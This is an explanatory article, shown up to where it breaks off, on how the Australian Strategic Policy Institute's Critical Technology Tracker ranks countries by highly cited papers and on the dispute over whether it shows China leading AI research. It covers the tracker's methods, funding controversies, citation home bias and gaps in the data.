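# The ASPI Critical Technology Tracker and the dispute over China's lead in AI research

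## How the tracker counts papers and ranks countries

The Critical Technology Tracker is a website and dataset that ranks countries by their research in technologies such as electric batteries, quantum computing and machine learning. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, launched it in March 2023. For each technology, ASPI collects scientific papers from five recent years, keeps the most-cited 10%, and calculates each country's share of them. In every edition so far, China has led in most of the technologies, including most of those in AI. ASPI treats a country's share as a leading indicator of its future technological capability. The details of the count matter because critics dispute whether citations measure the quality of research and whether a lead in research becomes a lead in technology.

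### ASPI and its funders

*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method and the first results. Jamie Gaida and Jennifer Wong-Leung are data scientists; their co-authors were Stephan Robin, a researcher at ASPI, and Danielle Cave, one of its directors. Funding came from the Global Engagement Center, a US State Department office that worked against foreign propaganda, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit concerned with technological competition between the United States and China.

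ASPI also has a long tie to the Australian government, which set it up in 2001. The Department of Defence still paid part of the institute's costs when the tracker launched, as Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues noted on the tracker's website. The government then paid for part of the next large update, presented in *ASPI’s two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024). Since 2025 ASPI has sold subscriptions to its data, according to its *Funding & Team* (2026). ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* list three technologies that visitors can open without a subscription (smart materials, supercapacitors and mesh networks), none of which belongs to AI.

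Before the tracker launched, James Laurenceson, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022), objected that ASPI was adding fast-growing support from foreign governments and industry to its public grants. Laurenceson argued that ASPI's charter asked for a range of views, but that on China it had led the "anti-Beijing charge". In March 2025 Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said ASPI had no credibility because it took money from the US Department of Defense, American diplomatic agencies and arms manufacturers and served their interests. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported Mao's remarks and cited Wall Street Journal figures showing that US government grants made up roughly 10 to 12 percent of ASPI's funding but had paid for about 70 percent of its research on China since 2019. Mao was criticizing ASPI as a whole, whereas Zhang (2023), in *Australian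 think tank biased on China's technology progress*, had criticized the tracker itself within days of its launch, claiming that ASPI wanted to spread a "China threat" theory and had no interest in an objective evaluation.

ASPI names its funders in each report and states that it remains "independent in the content of the research and in all editorial judgements". If the 70 percent figure is right, American money is important to ASPI's work on China, which is a reason to look closely at the choices ASPI made. The papers and their citation counts come from a commercial database that ASPI does not control. ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025) explains that the tracker's first list of technologies came, with small changes, from one the Australian Government published in 2022. But ASPI freely chose the search terms, which it has not published, and the wording of its conclusions.

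### From a search query to a country's share

ASPI treats the number of citations a paper has received, meaning references to it in other scientific papers, as a sign of its impact. Gaida and colleagues considered other data sources, but they found it complicated to assign patents to a country, could not get consistent international figures on venture capital, and thought that national strategy documents show ambition better than output. Papers, by contrast, follow similar conventions everywhere and list their authors' work addresses.

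The papers come from the Web of Science Core Collection, a database of journal articles and conference papers. ASPI's analysts write a separate keyword query for each technology and try to exclude irrelevant papers that use the same words. "Microsatellite", for instance, can mean a small satellite or a stretch of repeating DNA that matters in cancer diagnosis. The analysts also drop book reviews, letters and retracted papers. In 2023 the queries for 44 technologies returned about 2.2 million papers from 2018 to 2022, ranging from 871 on space launch systems to 526,738 on machine learning. A paper that matches several technologies counts in each. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an update in ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, uses a larger dataset of more than 9 million papers, or 7.7 million without duplicates.

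Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so ASPI groups each technology's papers by year of publication and classes the most cited 10% from each year as "high-impact". It counts only citations from within the Core Collection. Web of Science also offers a wider count that includes, among others, a Chinese and a Russian citation index, but ASPI rejected it to limit the influence of lower-quality journals whose authors favour papers from their own country.

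Some consequences of the 10% line are easy to miss:

- A paper just above the line counts exactly as much as the most cited paper of the year.
- The line is relative to the technology. A high-impact paper on coatings has beaten other papers on coatings, and its citation count may be far from what a paper on machine learning would need.
- As a field grows, so does its number of high-impact papers, and the later years of a five-year window weigh more than the earlier ones. In machine learning the yearly number ranged from 845 to 18,778 between 2003 and 2023, in the data of Wong Leung and colleagues.

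Other rankings use the top 1% of papers, but ASPI decided against it because some of its sets of papers are small. The 2023 query for AI algorithms and hardware accelerators found 2,172 papers over five years, so the top 1% would have been about 22 papers across all countries.

ASPI then divides the credit for each high-impact paper by fractional counting. A paper is worth one point, which its authors share equally, and each author's share is divided among the institutions that the author lists. On a paper with five authors, each author has 20%, and an author with two affiliations gives each institution 10%. Research teams often span several countries, and if every country on a paper received full credit, papers with dozens of authors would dominate the ranking.

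If a paper has five authors, with three in Beijing, one in California and one holding posts in both places, China receives 0.7 of the paper and the United States 0.3. The tracker credits countries by the address on the paper, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American total, and IBM's laboratory in Switzerland adds to the Swiss one.

ASPI adds up these fractions for each country and divides the sum by the number of high-impact papers in the technology. It ranks countries by the resulting share of high-impact papers. The research lead is the first country's share divided by the second's. A lead of 2 means that, by this count, the first country produced twice as much high-impact research as the second.

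### The H-index as a second measure

ASPI also calculates an H-index for countries and institutions. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005 to sum up the work of a single researcher. To find it, one lists the papers from the most cited to the least and goes down the list for as long as the number of citations is at least as large as the row number. The last such row is the H-index. Gaida and colleagues illustrate it with a small table, in which the index is 3:

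| Row number | Citations | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | One extreme count adds only 1 |
| 2 | 5 | Adds 1 |
| 3 | 3 | Last row where citations reach the row number |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | 0 | Papers without citations add nothing |

The H-index combines quantity with impact, since a country needs many well-cited papers to score highly. It pools papers from all five years, which favors those that are three to five years old, while the cutoff for the top 10% is set separately for each year. A country whose research has grown very recently would therefore probably look better on its share of top 10% papers than on its H-index.

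The two measures sometimes give different leaders. Among institutions working on quantum computing in 2023, the University of Maryland came first by high-impact papers and Delft University of Technology by H-index. When the top two countries swap places between the measures, ASPI describes the race as too close to call. More often, ASPI says, the lead is large and the same country is ahead on both. The H-index is still on the website, but Wong Leung and colleagues did not focus on it in 2024, and ASPI uses the share of high-impact papers to count the technologies in which it says China leads.

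### The monopoly-risk rule

ASPI rates every technology low, medium or high for what it calls technology monopoly risk. The rating measures only how concentrated high-impact papers are in one country, not market control. It combines the research lead with how many of the world's top ten institutions, ranked by high-impact papers, are in the leading country.

Every technology starts with a low rating. A medium rating requires the leading country to have at least five of the top ten institutions and at least twice the runner-up's share. A high rating requires at least eight of the institutions and at least three times the runner-up's share. Both conditions must hold, so a technology is still rated low if the leading country has 3.5 times the runner-up's share but only four of the top ten institutions.

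Technologies often narrowly missed a high rating in 2023. In advanced aircraft engines, China's lead was 4.15, well over the threshold, but it had only seven of the top ten institutions, so the rating was medium. In advanced optical communications, it had enough institutions, with eight, but its lead of 2.95 was just below the threshold.

The rating also depends on how the European Union is counted. ASPI ranks its members separately. Wong Leung and colleagues found that the EU as one bloc would come first in two of the 64 technologies they covered and second in 30. They point out that grouping the members can change the rating because it makes the runner-up larger.

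### Machine learning in 2023

Machine learning had the largest set of papers in the first edition, almost a quarter of the total, followed closely by nanoscale materials and manufacturing. ASPI defines machine learning as computer algorithms that learn and improve from data or experience. The query returned papers about the algorithms as well as papers that apply them, for example in medicine.

The search returned 526,738 papers from 2018 to 2022, of which 56,602 were high-impact. That is nearly 4,000 more than a tenth of the total, because many papers have the same citation count and ASPI keeps all those tied at the top-10% cutoff. China's share of the high-impact papers was 33.20%, or about 18,800 papers when the fractions are added up. The United States had 17.93%, or about 10,150. No other country reached 5%, though together the others produced nearly half of the high-impact papers.

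China's share of 33.20% divided by the American share of 17.93% gives a research lead of 1.85. Seven of the top ten institutions were Chinese, which was enough for a medium rating, but medium also required a lead of at least 2, so the rating was low. With the American share unchanged, China would have needed 35.86% to reach medium, or about 1,500 more of the 56,602 papers. The rating could therefore be low even when China had a wide lead in the number of papers.

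### What changed after 2023

ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) keeps the 10% cutoff, the fractional counting and the thresholds for monopoly risk used in 2023. The list of technologies has grown from 44 to 74, with 7 added in June 2023, 13 in September 2023 and 10 in December 2025, according to ASPI's *Our Reports*.

The underlying data changed more. For the 2024 report, ASPI extended its data back to 2003, rewrote its search terms and downloaded 7.8 million records, then cleaned these down to 6.8 million. The new search must have been much narrower in some fields. The 2023 query for biological manufacturing found 127,852 papers over five years. In the 2024 data, the field has at most 1,391 high-impact papers in any year, so it can have no more than about 14,000 papers in a year, or about 70,000 in five years. Part of any change in a country's share between the first and second editions may therefore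 come from the new search.

ASPI also changed how it grouped institutions. In 2023 it treated the University of California (ten campuses), the Indian Institutes of Technology (23 institutes) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (116 institutes) as single institutions. In 2024 it counted the Californian campuses and the Indian institutes separately but kept the Chinese Academy as one institution. This does not affect a country's share, since a paper from Berkeley is American either way, but it does affect the list of top institutions, which the monopoly rating depends on. The University of California ranked first in the world in machine learning in 2023. In 2024 nine of the top ten institutions in the field were Chinese, up from seven, and the regrouping may account for some of that increase.

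Later editions moved the five-year window forward, to 2020–2024 in December 2025 and to 2021–2025 in March 2026. The March update, The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, uses the same 10% threshold and two conditions for a high rating. ASPI intends to keep adjusting its search terms occasionally and is working on extending the tracker to patents.

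## ASPI's case that China leads AI research

The table gives the number of technologies in which China had the largest share of high-impact papers, and the number in which ASPI saw a high risk of a Chinese monopoly. Both numbers have risen each time ASPI has updated them since the tracker's launch.

| Published | Papers from | China leads in | Part of the list | High monopoly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
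| March 2023 | 2018–2022 | 37 of 44 | 84% | 8 |
| September 2023 | 2018–2022 | 52 of 64 | 81% | 14 |
| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | 57 of 64 | 89% | 24 |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 66 of 74 | 89% | 33 |
| March 2026 | 2021–2025 | 69 of 74 | 93% | 41 |

Part of the rise in China's total comes from ASPI adding technologies to its list. During 2023 ASPI added 20 technologies and kept the same five years of papers, so China's total rose by 15 while its share of the list fell slightly. In December 2025 China gained nine technologies. Eight were new to the list, and the ninth was small satellites, where China had overtaken the United States. Only the increases from 52 to 57 and from 66 to 69 are based on an unchanged list, and ASPI had rewritten its search terms before the first of them.

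Of the 44 technologies in the original tracker, China led in 37 in March 2023, 40 in August 2024 and 42 in March 2026, when the United States still led only in quantum computing and vaccines. China has therefore gained ground, though more slowly than the headline totals suggest.

Wong Leung and colleagues extended the comparison back two decades. In 2003–2007 the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies and China in three. By 2013–2017 China was ahead of the United States in 28. Some of the early rankings mean little because the fields barely existed. In adversarial AI, which deals with attacks on AI systems and defences against them, one year had a single high-impact paper. They warn about such small numbers. The rankings for machine learning are more reliable because it was already a large field in the 2000s. China's yearly output in machine learning passed that of the United States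 in 2017.

### The AI fields since 2023

In 2023 ASPI put ten technologies under "artificial intelligence, computing and communications", including 5G and distributed ledgers. Four of the ten are AI in a narrower sense, and the 2024 report has figures for a fifth, adversarial AI. The table's shares come from Gaida and colleagues for the first window and from Wong Leung and colleagues for the second. China leads except where the table names the United States.

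| Field | Leader and runner-up, 2018–2022 | Leader and runner-up, 2019–2023 | High risk in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 36.62%, 13.26% | 30.9%, 14.0% | No |
| Advanced data analytics | 31.23%, 15.45% | 33.2%, 14.4% | Yes |
| Machine learning | 33.20%, 17.93% | 36.5%, 15.4% | Yes |
| Adversarial AI | Not on the first list | 31.1%, 19.5% | No |
| Natural language processing | US 25.73%, China 23.57% | US 24.8%, China 24.1% | No |

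In 2023, China's widest lead in AI was in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, a category that includes chips built to run AI. The query found so few papers that only about 220 could have been high-impact, roughly 80 of them from China and 29 from the United States. China's share then fell by almost six percentage points in the 2024 report. Because there were so few papers and the search terms had changed, neither the size of the lead nor the fall should be relied on much.

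Advanced data analytics covers methods for drawing conclusions from very large datasets. In 2023 China had eight of the top ten institutions, enough for a high risk rating, but the rating also requires a lead of 3, and China's share was only about twice the American share. In 2024 it had nine of the ten, the other being Islamic Azad University in Iran, and its lead was 2.3. The lead reached 3 in ASPI's March 2026 update.

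Machine learning provides the strongest evidence for ASPI's case on AI. It is by far the largest of these fields, so a few papers cannot change the result. China's lead grew from 1.85 in the first report to 2.4 in the second because its own share rose and the American share fell. The monopoly rating went from low to medium to high in three years, so the lead had reached at least 3 by 2021–2025. The new search terms may account for some of the first increase, but they are unlikely to explain why the lead kept growing afterwards.

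The United States kept its lead longest in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. In 2003–2007 China was not among the top five countries, and Carnegie Mellon University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Microsoft dominated the research. Google increased its output rapidly from 2012 and led the field in 2017–2022. But the American lead in 2019–2023 was tiny, at fewer than 50 papers. Six of the top ten institutions were still American, with Google first, Meta seventh and Microsoft eighth, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University had entered the top five.

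Wong Leung and colleagues used the trend since 2010 to project that China would overtake the United States in yearly output of high-impact papers on natural language processing in 2024. In March 2026 ASPI announced that China had taken first place in its five-year ranking for the field. China also took the lead in genetic engineering in that update, although ASPI had not projected it to overtake the United States there until 2027. ASPI's projections of who will publish the most high-impact papers have therefore held up well, and underestimated China in at least one field. ASPI also projected that the United States would keep its lead in natural language processing beyond 2030 when all high-impact papers since 2003 are counted.

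ASPI added generative AI and computer vision to the list in its December 2025 update and immediately rated both high risk. According to ASPI, the United States was well ahead in both in the 2000s and China later overtook it, much as happened in the other new technologies. Generative AI, computer vision, machine learning and advanced data analytics were the four AI technologies that ASPI rated high risk in March 2026.

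### From papers to future capability

ASPI reads these figures as a sign of future capability, not as a measure of who has the better AI today. Its reasoning, spread over several reports, has four premises:

1. Citations pick out the research that matters most, so a country's share of the most-cited papers shows how much important research it produces.
2. Important research feeds inventions. Inventors draw on highly cited papers far more than on others, and the resulting patents are worth more.
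3. A country that produces much of this research builds up the skilled people, institutions and knowledge that it needs to turn research into technology.
4. Such an advantage is slow to build and hard to catch up with. Wong Leung and colleagues estimate that a developing country needs about two decades to reach world-leading research.

If all four hold, a large share of high-impact papers now should mean strong technology later. ASPI's best example is electric batteries. China's share of high-impact papers on batteries rose from 10% in 2003 to 75% in 2023, while the American share fell from 30% to 5%. By 2022 China accounted for 77% of battery production. Taiwan's chip industry suggests the delay between research and technology can be long. Taiwan ranked third in research on advanced chips in 2003–2007 and only seventh in 2019–2023, yet it makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

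Gaida and colleagues also argue that a tool like the tracker would have made China's 2021 test of a hypersonic missile less surprising. China produced 48.49% of high-impact papers in the relevant field, advanced aircraft engines, in 2018–2022.

These cases make the argument plausible, but ASPI chose them already knowing how they had turned out. Research was also not the only cause in batteries. Wong Leung and colleagues mention a reported US$29 billion in Chinese subsidies and tax breaks for electric vehicles between 2009 and 2022. A fairer test would take all 60 technologies in which the United States led research in 2003–2007 and count those in which it has the best technology now. ASPI has the research data for that comparison but discusses individual cases instead.

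### What the patent study supports

ASPI also uses statistics to support the link between papers and inventions. Gaida and colleagues cite a finding that patents refer to 80% of the most-cited 0.01% of papers, 60% of the top 0.1% and 40% of the top 1%, but to almost none of the bottom half. The figures come from *Science quality and the value of inventions* by Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019), who matched about 43 million scientific publications with 4.8 million patented inventions. The inventions had patents granted in Europe or the United States and first filed between 1985 and 2012. Poege and colleagues ranked the papers by the citations they received from other papers in their first three years, then checked which ones the patents cited.

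None of the three percentages describes the top 10%, which is the group ASPI counts. The study does give the average number of patents that refer to a paper at each level:

| Paper's rank by citations | Average number of patents referring to it |
|---|---|
| Bottom half | 0.04 |
| Between the top 10% and the top 5% | 0.38 |
| Between the top 5% and the top 1% | 0.76 |
| Between the top 1% and the top 0.1% | 2.35 |
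| Between the top 0.1% and the top 0.01% | 8.10 |
| Top 0.01% | 23.36 |

Weighting each level by its size gives an average of about 0.8 patents citing each paper in the top 10%, compared with 0.16 for all papers. The top 10% also receives about half of all patent citations to papers. The study therefore supports ASPI's cutoff as a way to select research that inventors use unusually often.

Patent references are spread unevenly within the top 10%, however. The lower half of the group receives only about a quarter of them, while the top 1% of all papers receives almost two fifths. Most papers in the top 10% are not cited by any patent, and even in the top 1% only 40% are. Since ASPI weights all these papers equally, two countries with the same share could contribute very different amounts to inventions if one has more papers at the very top.

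Poege and colleagues also tested whether patents that build on better science are more valuable, measuring value mainly by later citations from US patents. They ranked patents by the most-cited paper each one refers to. Patents in the top 10% received about 10.2 citations within five years, compared with 4.9 for the bottom 10% and 5.1 for patents that refer to no paper. This is the basis for ASPI's statement that later patents cite those built on high-quality science twice as often. Poege and colleagues call their results descriptive and leave the causes to future work. Controlling for who had applied for the patent removed about a third of the correlation, and controlling for other features of the patents removed about half.

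The study is less useful for AI because its patent data end in 2012, before most of today's AI industry existed, and because the relationship was weaker for computer science papers than for papers in chemistry or physics. An earlier version of the study also found that the relationship weakened substantially among patents filed after 2000.

The earlier version also compares countries. If the best paper behind a patent had 10% more citations, the patent had about 0.3% more citations from US patents when the applicant was American, and about 0.2% more when the applicant was Chinese. For citations from European patents, the Chinese effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The Chinese sample had only about 54,000 patents, against 2 million American ones, and is too old to show much about Chinese companies now. Still, the results give no sign that China was especially good at turning highly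 cited science into valuable patents.

ASPI's conclusion also depends on the benefits of research staying in the country that produced it, which the patent study does not test. An American company's patent that cites a Chinese paper would count as evidence that the paper was useful, even though the invention is American. Poege and colleagues found nearly the same relationship after they removed patents that cite the inventors' own papers or papers from the applicant's own organization, so good science evidently helps inventors at other organizations. They did not check how often those inventors were in another country. Since anyone can read a published paper, the assumption that the benefits stay in one country is the weakest part of ASPI's argument.

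### Where the top researchers work

ASPI also tracks where researchers with highly cited papers studied and where they work. It gets their education history from ORCID, a registry where researchers can list their degrees and jobs under a permanent identifier.

ASPI's 2023 results for AI showed a more even balance between the United States and China than the paper counts did. The United States employed more of the top researchers in natural language processing. In advanced data analytics, the two countries employed about the same number, although China had twice as many high-impact papers. In AI algorithms and hardware accelerators, China employed more than twice as many as the United States. For machine learning, ASPI could trace 14,525 researchers who wrote papers in the most-cited 25%. Many had gone to the United States for postgraduate training, and a significant share of those trained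 there then left for China, South Korea, the European Union and elsewhere.

Across all 44 technologies, a fifth of China's high-impact papers had authors with postgraduate training in a country in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

In December 2025 ASPI extended the analysis to the researchers who wrote the top 1% of papers, with all technologies combined. The United States employed the largest share of them, and China came second, narrowly ahead of the European Union. The United States also ranked first for researchers who wrote the top 10% of papers, even though China led in 66 of the 74 technologies when ASPI counted papers from the same years with the same 10% cutoff.

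The gap may come from the sample. ORCID profiles are voluntary, and in 2023 ASPI could trace only researchers who had listed both a first degree and a postgraduate one. If researchers in China fill in their profiles less often than those in the United States, the data understate how many of the top authors work in China. If both groups fill them in equally often, the United States employs more of the people who write highly cited papers. China would then lead in papers because each of its authors receives more credit, either by publishing more highly cited papers or by working in smaller teams.

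## Do highly cited papers measure the quality of AI research?

ASPI assumes that the most-cited papers are the most important and calls a country's share of them a "quality" metric, though it concedes "certain limitations to defining quality in this way". Marina Zhang, writing for UTS (2023), criticized the tracker, arguing that citation counts do not measure quality accurately and favor large organizations when self-citations are included. Studies of science in general provide more detailed evidence. They do not discuss the tracker, but they examine the kind of count ASPI makes, using data from the same commercial database.

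### More papers or better papers

A country's share of high-impact papers depends on how many papers it publishes and what proportion of them reach the top 10%. For example, if country A publishes 40,000 papers on a technology and 10% of them are high-impact (the world average), it has 4,000 high-impact papers. If country B publishes 15,000 and 16% of them are high-impact, it has 2,400. ASPI would rank A first with a research lead of 1.67, although a paper from B is more likely to be high-impact.

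Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff (2022), in *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications*, counted how many papers from each country were among the most-cited 1% of all papers published in 2019. In multidisciplinary engineering, 1.52% of China's papers and 1.49% of American papers made the top 1%. But China had published 27,393 papers in the field and the United States 8,440, so China had 416 papers in the top group and the United States 126. China's 3.3-to-1 lead is large enough to meet one of ASPI's two conditions for a high monopoly risk, and nearly all of it comes from publishing more papers.

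ASPI's ranking combines the quality and quantity of research, although Gaida and colleagues wrote that they ranked countries by quality rather than quantity. Combining the two is defensible for ASPI's purpose, since a country with 4,000 important papers probably has more trained people and more ideas to draw on than a country with 2,400. But the ranking is a poor guide to whose research is better on average.

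China's papers have become more highly cited as well as more numerous. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2014), in *The European Union, China, and the United States in the Top-1%*, found that in the 2000s the proportion of China's papers among the most cited 1% and 10% was below the world average. By 2019, across all fields, 1.67% of China's papers were in the top 1%, compared with 1.62% of American papers and 1.13% of those from the European Union. Wagner and colleagues judged the difference between China and the United States too small to be statistically significant.

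### Citations from home

Researchers in every large scientific country cite their compatriots more than one would expect, and researchers in China do so most. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) measured this home bias using 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading English-language journals between 2000 and 2021, and about 202 million citations to them from papers anywhere in Web of Science.

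A large country will receive many citations from home even if nobody is biased, because so many of the world's researchers work there. If researchers paid no attention to nationality, a country that publishes 15% of the world's papers would supply about 15% of the citations to its own work. Qiu and colleagues define home bias as the actual percentage of citations from home minus this expected percentage. The expected percentages in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

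| Country | Citations that come from home | Expected without bias | Home bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 |

China's home bias was already 28.5 points for articles published in 2000, and it has grown since, while other countries' stayed fairly stable. China had the largest home bias of any country in 18 of the 20 fields. Distance and language did not explain China's bias.

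Qiu and colleagues then reduced each country's home citations to the expected number. This removed 42.3% of China's citations and 15.9% of those of the United States, and China fell from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. But the ranking combines 22 years of data, so it is a poor guide to where China stands now. China's share of the articles in these journals rose from 1.1% at the start of the period to 25.8% at the end, and its share in computer science rose from 2.4% to 42.5%.

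What would the same correction do to the tracker? Qiu and colleagues adjusted total citations, not the number of papers above a cutoff, so only a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that each country's high-impact papers fell by the same percentage as its citations:

- In machine learning, China's lead in 2019–2023 would shrink from 2.4 to about 1.6. China would still be first.
- A lead of 3, the minimum for a high monopoly rating, would shrink to about 2.1, which is only enough for a medium one.
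- In natural language processing, where China has only recently overtaken the United States, it would need an uncorrected lead of about 1.5 to stay in first place.

So home bias could plausibly change the monopoly ratings and which country leads in the close races, but it probably does not explain China's first place in machine learning.

The correction may also be too strong, because it treats all the extra domestic citations as undeserved, when some may go to colleagues working on the same problems. Qiu and colleagues did not establish why Chinese researchers cite each other so much, but they suggest that researchers may want to please senior figures who influence funding and promotion. They support this with their finding that, in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic.

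Gaida and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that "parochial citation practices" raise the citation rates of countries that publish a lot. A year later, Wong Leung and colleagues discussed "clubbing", in which researchers cite people in their own professional networks. They responded that ASPI relies on the Core Collection partly because it has strict standards for admitting journals. This only partly addresses the problem because Qiu and colleagues found China's bias in citations to leading international journals, so excluding weaker national journals does not remove it. ASPI could apply a correction like theirs and publish both rankings, but so far it has published only the uncorrected one.

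Fraud could distort the count too. Businesses known as paper mills sell fabricated papers, and some groups of researchers agree to cite each other. ASPI removes retracted papers, but this excludes only the cases that journals have caught. Gaida and colleagues also mention the large bonuses that Chinese researchers received for papers in top journals, although China banned such payments in 2020, according to a news report they cite. This evidence doesn't show how many of China's high-impact papers are fraudulent.

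### The top 10% or the top 1%

Across science as a whole, Chinese papers are about as common in the top 1% by citations as in the top 10%, which suggests that ASPI's top 10% cutoff doesn't favor China. *Fact of the Week* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, summarizes a Japanese government count that gave China 26.6% of the papers in the top 10% and 27.2% of those in the top 1%. The United States had 24.9% of the top 1%.

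Wagner and colleagues' result for 2019, from a study that Gaida and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion, but it depends on a disputed choice about whether to adjust for field. Papers in some fields attract far more citations than papers in others, so analysts usually divide a paper's citations by the average for its field. The US National Science Board did this in a 2020 report and found the United States well ahead of China in the top 1%. Wagner and colleagues did not adjust for field and found the two countries level.

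Wagner and colleagues gave two reasons for not adjusting citation counts by field. A few papers with enormous citation counts pull up a field's average, which makes it a bad standard for an ordinary paper. Databases also assign papers to fields by journal, though one journal may publish work from several fields. David Campbell, chief scientist of the research-analytics firm Science-Metrix, objected that without the adjustment, a country could do well just because its researchers work in fields where people cite heavily. Wagner and colleagues accepted that fields differ but thought unadjusted counts might give a better picture of a country's overall standing.

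ASPI avoids much of this dispute because it ranks papers within each technology and does not divide by an average. But Gaida and colleagues explain in a note that citation rates differ within machine learning between computer scientists, who often try to improve the algorithms, and medical researchers, who apply them. A paper on detecting tumors in scans competes for the same top 10% as a paper on a new way to train neural networks. A country's share of that top 10% rises if it does more of its machine-learning research in the more highly cited field. Gaida and colleagues say that comparing papers within a technology reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

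The results also depend on how countries share credit for joint papers. Wagner and colleagues gave each country full credit, whereas ASPI splits it. When they compared their results with older ones based on split credit, splitting appeared to lower the American figure more than the Chinese one. The older results were also adjusted for field, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting credit, but it suggests that ASPI's fractional counting may help China slightly relative to the United States.

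### What the database misses in AI

AI researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and many first post it online as preprints, before peer review. ASPI includes conference papers if they are in the Core Collection, but its reports do not list which AI conferences that covers. Coverage must be good in some areas, since Google came first in natural language processing and its researchers publish mostly at conferences. Coverage of machine learning is harder to judge. If the database were missing most papers from one of the three big conferences, the count would leave out some of the most highly selected research in the field.

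The tracker counts preprints only if a journal or conference later publishes them. For example, OpenAI released its 2023 report on GPT-4 as a preprint, so the tracker would give the United States no credit for it, however often other researchers cited it. ASPI also leaves out citations that appear only in preprints, because it counts only citations from within the Core Collection.

Unpublished research is a bigger gap. Gaida and colleagues say that the tracker leaves out classified work and research that companies keep private, which together make up a great deal of AI research. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, found that industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. The developers of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose those systems' training code,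 model size, dataset size or training time. All three companies are American, so the tracker probably understates American research on the most advanced models. Chinese companies also keep some of their work secret, and nobody can count the unpublished work on either side.

On the other hand, Gaida and colleagues think that leaving out non-English journals may slightly underestimate China, along with Japan, Germany and France. English papers make up 99.97% of ASPI's high-impact papers between 2003 and 2023, while about 93% of China's science and technology journals publish in Chinese. China also has its own citation databases, the largest covering more than 14,000 journals. Gaida and colleagues expect the effect to be small because researchers at China's most prestigious universities prefer international journals. In AI, the missing company research seems likely to matter more than the missing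 journals.

### Small fields and secret search terms

ASPI's 2023 result for AI algorithms and hardware accelerators is based on 229 high-impact papers over five years. Treating them as a random sample gives China's lead of 2.76 a margin of error from about 1.8 to 4.2. The low end would mean a low monopoly rating, and the high end would exceed the threshold of 3 for a high one. On this calculation, China would still rank first, but the size of its lead is uncertain. For machine learning, with 56,602 high-impact papers, the same calculation gives a range of only 1.81 to 1.90. Chance therefore has little effect on that result, although the range does not account for errors from home bias or missing papers.

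The 2024 search was little help with the small field of AI algorithms and hardware, where it found 4,082 papers over 21 years. Of these, 434 were high-impact, with no more than 90 in any one year. A field that includes the chips for training and running AI models surely produces more research. Much of it may be in other categories, such as machine learning or integrated circuits, but outsiders cannot check because ASPI does not publish its search terms.

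ASPI withholds its search terms so that countries, organizations and individuals cannot manipulate later editions. A university that knew the terms could add them to the abstracts of papers only loosely related to a technology. This would work best for papers that were already highly cited, because they would still need enough citations to reach the top 10%. The risk is real, but secrecy is a serious drawback because outsiders cannot check the terms that determine which papers count as machine learning. A query that captured more medical applications, or fewer conference papers on algorithms, could change the shares considerably. ASPI could let independent reviewers test the queries in confidence, or publish the 2023 versions, which it has since replaced. Publishing the old terms would reveal part of the new ones, but it would let others reproduce the first edition.

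Other researchers have been more open. Wagner and colleagues printed their database queries in their article, and Qiu and colleagues put their replication materials online. A critic checking the tracker's AI rankings must pay for the results and would still not see the search terms.

Gaida and colleagues hoped that debate would focus on the overall trends rather than the merits of different methods. The trends are more reliable than any single percentage, because many of the method's flaws stay roughly the same from year to year. But home bias has been growing in China, and it may account for some of the growth in China's share of high-impact papers.

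### Other counts of AI research

Outsiders cannot repeat ASPI's count, so the best available check is to compare it with other organizations' counts. Stanford HAI also puts China first in both the number of AI papers and the citations they receive. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a news summary of the Stanford figures, Chinese papers received 20.6% of all citations to AI research and American papers 12.6%, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. This lead is much smaller than the one ASPI found for machine learning, which was 2.4 to 1 in 2019–2023 and at least 3 to 1 in 2021–2025. The methods also differ, since ASPI counts papers above a citation cutoff and Stanford adds up all citations.

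In the same figures, China published 17.8% of AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, so China had 2.4 times as many papers but only 1.6 times as many citations. The average American paper therefore received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. If the summary is accurate, China's lead in AI citations comes entirely from publishing more papers. This does not show that a higher proportion of American papers would reach ASPI's top 10%, because a few very highly cited papers can raise an average a lot.

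Stanford HAI found that China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The United States could still have had more in 2024, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that China produces only large numbers of mediocre papers.

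## Does a lead in research mean a lead in technology?

ASPI counts a country as leading in research when it has the most high-impact papers. News coverage of the tracker has often confused this with a lead in technology, which a country has when its companies or armed forces have the best products.

### How the press and Congress reported the tracker

Some outlets reported the lead as one in research, which is what ASPI measures. The Japan Times (2023) wrote that China was beating Western democracies "in research output" in 37 of 44 technologies. The scientific journal Nature also used the word "research" in the headline of You's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (December 2025).

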